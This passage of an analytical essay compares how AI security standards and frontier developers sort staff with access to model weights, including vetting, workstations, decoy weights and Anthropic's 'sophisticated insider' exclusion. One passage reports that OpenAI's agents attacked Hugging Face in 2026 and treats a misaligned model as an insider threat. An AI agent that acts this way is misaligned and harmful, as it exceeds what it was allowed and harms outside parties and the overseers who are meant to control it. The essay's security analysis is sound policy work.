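The disclosure form copies the one that applicants for US government clearances fill in, but a company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use. Rescreening is only slightly more frequent at higher levels. Over ten years, someone at SenL-1 would be rescreened six or seven times and someone at SenL-5 about nine times. The levels differ more in their interviews, monitoring and agreements.

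The SenL-3 limits on second jobs would have covered the AI company Ding was promoting. But such limits depend on the employee reporting the job or somebody else noticing it. They would have given Google clearer grounds to act once it knew about the company, but might not have helped it find out sooner.

The standard's building rules make it hard to maintain the separation that its levels seem to draw between most researchers and the few custodians who handle weights. Every computer that can reach the protected network must be in a Red Zone, a shielded area with guarded entrances. Only people cleared to SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and they must work in the presence of a second authorised person. Everyone else, including staff at SenL-4, needs a SenL-5 escort the whole time.

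Suppose 300 researchers need to use the protected network and the company has 20 custodians. If each custodian escorted five researchers all day, only 100 researchers could work, and the custodians would have no time for anything else. The company would probably clear most of its researchers to SenL-5, including many who never touch the weights. The five levels would then matter less than who needs to be in the room. A separate document defines the levels more fully and covers exceptions, so it may address this problem.

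Those building rules also determine which computer a researcher uses. The protected network has no connection to the internet, so nobody at any level can read email or browse the web on it. Code and data from outside must stay in a separate area while software checks them for malicious content and staff review anything it flags. A researcher who wanted to try a newly published method would have to wait for that check. These rules are stricter than those for a privileged access workstation, which can usually open a short list of approved sites.

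The standard builds on a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency, and includes NIST's advice on insider threats. NIST observes that some insider crimes follow "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior and conflicts with coworkers", and suggests using personnel records to focus monitoring. At an AI company, a researcher who keeps objecting to a planned release might fit that description. A company that followed the advice would need a rule that raising a safety concern never counts as a warning sign.

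Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former security chief at Google DeepMind contributed to the standard, though the drafters say contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. No company has to follow it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which describes the group behind the standard, acknowledges that current best practice at frontier companies does not reach SL5. The group wants companies to be able to switch to that level within about six months of deciding to.

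The drafters warn that companies may need the government's help with vetting, and American officials have started to offer it. A June 2026 national security memorandum told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and Just Security reports that the memorandum listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one kind of support. A company that accepted would get better information about its staff, but it would also have to decide how to treat someone the government distrusts for reasons the government won't disclose.

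### What governments ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to treating researchers and administrators as one group. Developers can voluntarily sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its section on insider threats calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to unreleased weights. The same checks apply to anyone with access to the systems that control those permissions, so a scientist who can open a checkpoint gets the same vetting as an engineer who runs the permission system.

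Several of the Code's other measures would affect researchers every day:

- Only the people and software that need the weights may have access, with multi-factor sign-in, and the company reviews the list at least every six months.
- The company keeps a register of every device and location where it stores weights.
- Software raises an alert if somebody copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage.
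- The company limits how many people can reach the weights other than through a hardened interface.

The Code doesn't set a number for that last group, whereas RAND suggests caps. It also doesn't specify a dedicated workstation or restricted browsing for people who can read weights, and signatories can use different measures that achieve the same objectives. A laboratory could therefore meet these measures while its researchers read email on the laptops they use to start jobs on the weights, as long as the weights stayed off those laptops.

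US guidance from NIST assesses positions and user accounts separately. Its personnel controls ask an organisation to rate every position by the damage that misconduct in it could cause, and to screen people before they get access. By that measure, a researcher with raw checkpoint access belongs near the top. But NIST defines a privileged user as someone trusted to perform security functions that ordinary users may not perform. Reading a checkpoint isn't a security function, so the same researcher counts as an ordinary user when the organisation decides whose accounts need the strictest protection.

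The split is clearer in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance that the US National Security Agency and six partner agencies in the US and allied countries issued in 2024. It tells organisations to distinguish users from administrators and to require privileged access workstations for administrative access. For weights, it recommends hardened interfaces and isolated storage. The agencies wrote for organisations that run AI systems built by others, which may explain why they didn't consider researchers who need to open the weights. Even so, the guidance is the closest thing to an official American rule on who needs a dedicated workstation around AI models, and it bases that requirement on a person's job.

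In November 2023, the UK's NCSC and its American and other partners published guidelines for secure AI development. The guidelines recommend that developers control access to models, data and training pipelines "in research and development as well as deployment". Research is therefore not exempt, but each company decides which controls are appropriate.

California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders, but it doesn't prescribe any security measures. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but unauthorised access to weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a researcher copied an unreleased checkpoint to a personal drive and nobody was hurt, the company could discover the copy and dismiss the researcher without having to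 report it as a critical safety incident.

None of these governments requires administrator-grade controls for researchers. The EU comes closest on vetting and headcount, while the American guidance reserves the workstation for administrators.

### Anthropic's October 2024 plans

Anthropic has published more than other developers about staff who can reach weights, and its documents show how much depends on a definition. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the protections a model needs as it becomes more capable, in stages called AI Safety Levels. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described what it planned for the third stage, ASL-3, and said that many of the security measures were already in place. The plans were non-binding, but several of them resemble the administrator's bundle:

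- Nobody would keep permanent high-privilege access to weights. People would get temporary access, with the fewest permissions possible.
- Each request would need a hardware security key, a written justification and another employee's approval.
- Every staff computer would run only approved software.
- Researchers would get tools that work without direct access to the weights.

The rules on weights applied to anyone who wanted access, whatever their job. The plans did not include a separate computer for sensitive work or a ban on general browsing, the administrator-grade controls that researchers would notice most.

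Anthropic also planned to place fake model weights on its systems as a trap. A decoy avoids much of the false-alarm problem that weakens ordinary monitoring of researchers, because researchers have no legitimate need to open it. It works only if the company puts it somewhere researchers don't routinely access. A researcher who runs a script over every checkpoint in a shared folder will open the fake one too, and after a few such accidents the security team will start to ignore the alerts.

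### Who counts as a sophisticated insider?

In May 2025 Anthropic issued version 2.2 of the policy. It promised to make the company highly protected against most attempts to steal weights, and it listed internal employees among the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand, along with criminal groups and corporate spies. A footnote then divided employees into two groups:

- A *basic insider* has no access, permanent or temporary, to systems that process model weights.
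- A *sophisticated insider* has permanent access to such systems or can request temporary access.

Anthropic committed to robust controls against basic insiders but excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the scope of ASL-3. The earlier wording had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic described the change as minor.

An insider's access, not skill, determines whether they count as sophisticated. A new engineer who can request a checkpoint for an afternoon is a sophisticated insider, while a skilled hacker in the sales department is a basic one. The commitment does not cover any researcher with raw checkpoint access.

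Under the SL5 standard, greater access brings closer vetting and monitoring. The footnote instead removed people with access to the weights from the list of threats that Anthropic said it could withstand. Anthropic could still require approvals and keep logs for these people, as it had planned, but outsiders could no longer hold it to a standard for them.

The footnote also counts people who "can request" access as sophisticated insiders. Suppose a company where 300 people have permanent access to the weights cuts that number to 20 and lets the other 280 request access for a day at a time. The company is clearly safer, because a stolen password becomes much less useful, but all 300 people are still sophisticated insiders. The number falls only if the company stops letting some people request access, for example by giving them a hardened interface instead.

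Critics outside the company quickly objected, partly because Anthropic hadn't defined "systems that process model weights", so they couldn't tell how many people the exclusion covered. A server that answers a researcher's questions processes weights. If using such a server counts as access, almost the whole technical staff is exempt, but if only people who can read the weight files count, the group might be quite small.

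Another objection concerned criminals, who remained in scope. A gang that wants a model will often start by hijacking an employee's account, and the most useful accounts belong to people with access to the weights. The policy didn't explain whether such a theft would count as the work of a criminal group, which ASL-3 had to stop, or of a sophisticated insider, which it didn't. This seems to me the strongest point against the footnote, 

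because a company can't claim to withstand criminals if its promise lapses whenever they use the right person's laptop.

The critics also argued that staff judge security by asking themselves how easily they could take the weights. Once the policy excluded the people best able to answer that question, a researcher who knew an easy way to take them had less basis for saying that the company was breaking its own rules.

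The new wording took effect on 14 May, about a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protection. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes that step as preparation for models that were increasingly likely to need it. Partly because of this timing, some critics suspected that the company had been unable to meet the older wording. They had no direct evidence and accepted that there could be innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to maintain.

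According to one critic's summary, Anthropic justified the change by arguing that theft contributes little to the dangers ASL-3 addresses. The main danger is that a model might help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, and amateurs are unlikely to recruit an AI researcher. Critics replied that someone might steal a model for commercial reasons and then let it spread to those amateurs. They also pointed out that ASL-3 had to suffice until a model reached the next threshold, by which time it might be able to speed up AI research considerably and be worth far more to a thief. Anthropic's argument is reasonable for the weapons risk in 2025, but much weaker for models that can do research.

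### Do a cloud provider's staff count?

A later dispute showed that the definition of a sophisticated insider was unclear even to people who had studied it. Anthropic runs its models on computers owned by large cloud companies, and one critic pointed out that some of those companies' managers and technicians can physically reach machines that process the weights. If they counted as sophisticated insiders, he argued, the exemption might cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 that most readers of the policy would have guessed. If they didn't count, Anthropic had promised protection against them, and he doubted that it had it.

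An Anthropic employee replied that he had understood the term to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and that he had asked colleagues but still didn't know why the footnote was worded differently. He thought the cloud companies' other staff were in scope and that Anthropic was well protected against them. Another participant cited Amazon's servers, which are designed so that Amazon's own operators can't read customers' data. The critic replied that someone with unlimited time alone with the hardware could probably still defeat such protections. The participants couldn't settle the matter because the number of people with each kind of access isn't public.

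The estimates are one person's guesses, but the exchange does establish that a rule based on access needs to specify the kind of access. Reading weight files, running jobs on them, administering the servers and having physical access to the servers are all different, yet a single phrase about "systems" covers all four.

### What Anthropic has published since

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, a complete rewrite. It now publishes Risk Reports on its deployed models alongside the Frontier Safety Roadmap. In explaining the change, Anthropic wrote that it had hoped to coordinate with governments on safeguards that are difficult for one company to achieve alone. Its public summaries of the April and May 2026 revisions cover research automation, outside review and weapons thresholds, but don't mention insiders.

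Anthropic has reported elsewhere that it uses two-party authorization and has cut the number of standing accounts, which is better evidence of current practice. Both measures apply to people according to what they can access, which fits the October 2024 plans well. They show that researchers were still subject to controls despite being left out of the 2025 commitment. Anthropic hasn't said how many accounts remain or how many belong to researchers.

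In February 2026 the company also expanded the channels for staff to report possible breaches of the policy and added a way to ask about them informally. It published the new reporting rules in March. These channels partly address the critics' worry about employees who know how they could take the weights, but they work best if the policy contains a commitment that employees can hold the company to.

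*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on internal AI models, reports that an unauthorised group reached Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor, on the day the company announced a limited release of the model. The essay's account concerns use of the model, and nothing in it suggests that anyone obtained the weights. The incident shows why the EU Code names contractors alongside employees, since a company that sorted only its own staff into levels would have missed this route.

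### OpenAI: by role, then by project

OpenAI's 2024 description of its research infrastructure is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows an approach based on access. A researcher and an administrator who wanted the same role would both have requested it through AccessManager. OpenAI didn't describe a special computer for either.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its security after accusing DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, of copying its models. OpenAI began restricting sensitive work to named groups, and staff could discuss a project in shared offices only with colleagues who were also cleared for it. It kept some of its technology on computers with no outside connection, used fingerprint checks for certain rooms, and blocked internet connections unless somebody had approved them. These changes classified researchers by project, which protects ideas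 as well as weights, but they probably interfered with conversations between colleagues more than a rule about checkpoints would have.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI focused its security measures on what jobs and models could reach. Its public account of these measures describes no new security class for researchers. An agent that starts jobs under a researcher's account may have been the more urgent problem, and it makes classifying by job title less useful because an agent has no title. The SL5 drafters call a misaligned model "a distinct form of insider threat", but their first draft includes no measures specific to it.

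### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, proposed something very close to putting researchers under administrators' controls. It described increasingly strict security levels for increasingly dangerous models. One level would stop anyone outside the core research team from accessing the raw model on their own authority. The next would allow access to models only from hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging. At the highest level, people would generally have no access to the weights.

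Google DeepMind's framework first proposed restricting everyone except core researchers, who need the weights most and are also best able to steal them. It turned to workstations only after that, and treated removing human access as the strongest measure. The company presented these steps as possible mitigations for future models and didn't claim to have them in place. Later versions replaced the descriptions with recommended RAND levels, up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. RAND's measures against insiders begin at SL3, so the newer framework still implies limits on researchers, but it no longer mentions their computers.

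Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, takes the simpler approach of reducing the number of people with access. If Meta judged a model to be high risk, it would not release the model and would limit access to a core research team. If it judged a model to be critical risk, it would stop development and limit access to a small number of experts. Neither rule describes how the people who keep access should work. Meta also declined to sign the EU Code, so it hasn't accepted the Code's six-monthly reviews of who can access the weights.

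xAI's Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, states that the company's security is good enough to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. It published this in the same month that, by its own account, it discovered Li's copying. Li was an employee with authorised access, and xAI doesn't allege that he took weights. But a single engineer with a job offer from a competitor is about as plain an example of a motivated non-state actor as one could find, and the framework didn't explain whether the claim covered people like him.

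Most developers' policies have the same gap. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies, including all of those discussed here. It found that they share a commitment to weight security, which it summarises as preventing access to the weights "by unauthorized actors". A researcher who can copy a checkpoint is an authorised actor, so a company can meet this commitment and still have a model stolen by one of its own staff.

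### Are there still weights on laptops?

In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that some model weights were on researchers' laptops, which is still the most striking public account of how researchers handle them. She also guessed that a few of the most advanced laboratories might be starting on parts of SL4, and stressed that nobody states this publicly. Both can be true because a company can build a very secure cluster while an older copy of a model remains on a machine that its security team has forgotten.

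Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have tightened the environments where research jobs run, and signatories of the EU Code have agreed to keep a register of every place they store weights. Frontier models have also grown too large to run on a laptop, which removes the main reason for keeping one there. These changes make the practice less likely at the leading companies, but it may not have ended. None of these companies has published the result of a search for stray copies, and smaller models, compressed versions and old checkpoints would still fit on a laptop.

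### What outsiders can't see

To judge whether a company treats its researchers like administrators, an outsider would need to know four things: how many people can read unreleased weights, how many more can request access, whether those people use a separate computer for that work, and how often anyone uses the emergency procedure for bypassing the rules. No developer discussed here has published all four. Delaney and colleagues asked companies to report the first two, and a company could publish rounded figures without helping an attacker much. The other two are harder to publish because an intruder would learn from them which laptops to target.

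The table covers what the standards ask and what the developers have described in public. Their actual practice may be stricter or looser.

| Source | How it sorts staff | What applies to a researcher with raw checkpoint access | What isn't public |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | By the access a position gives | High-level vetting and monitoring; two-person rules; no internet on the protected network | Whether any company has put its staff into the five levels |
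| EU Code of Practice | By access to weights or to the systems that control them | Background checks; six-monthly access reviews; a limit on numbers | How many people each signatory allows |
| US agency guidance | Vetting by potential damage; workstations by job | Screening, but no dedicated workstation | How far developers follow it |
| California law | No classes | Whatever the developer says it does | Internal thefts that cause no injury |
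| Anthropic | By access to weights | Two-party authorization; fewer standing accounts; approved software only | How many people have access or can request it; whether the 2025 exclusion still reflects its thinking |
| OpenAI | By role and by project | Approval by several people; limits on outgoing traffic; restricted project groups | Which computers researchers use to reach weights |
| Google DeepMind | By membership of the core research team, in its 2024 plan | RAND's measures, if a model reaches the relevant threshold | Whether it ever built the hardened workstations |
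| Meta | By membership of a small team, for risky models | A limit on numbers | Any rules for the people in that team |
| xAI | No public classes | Monitoring software on company laptops, according to its complaint against Li | Whether its security claim covers its own engineers |
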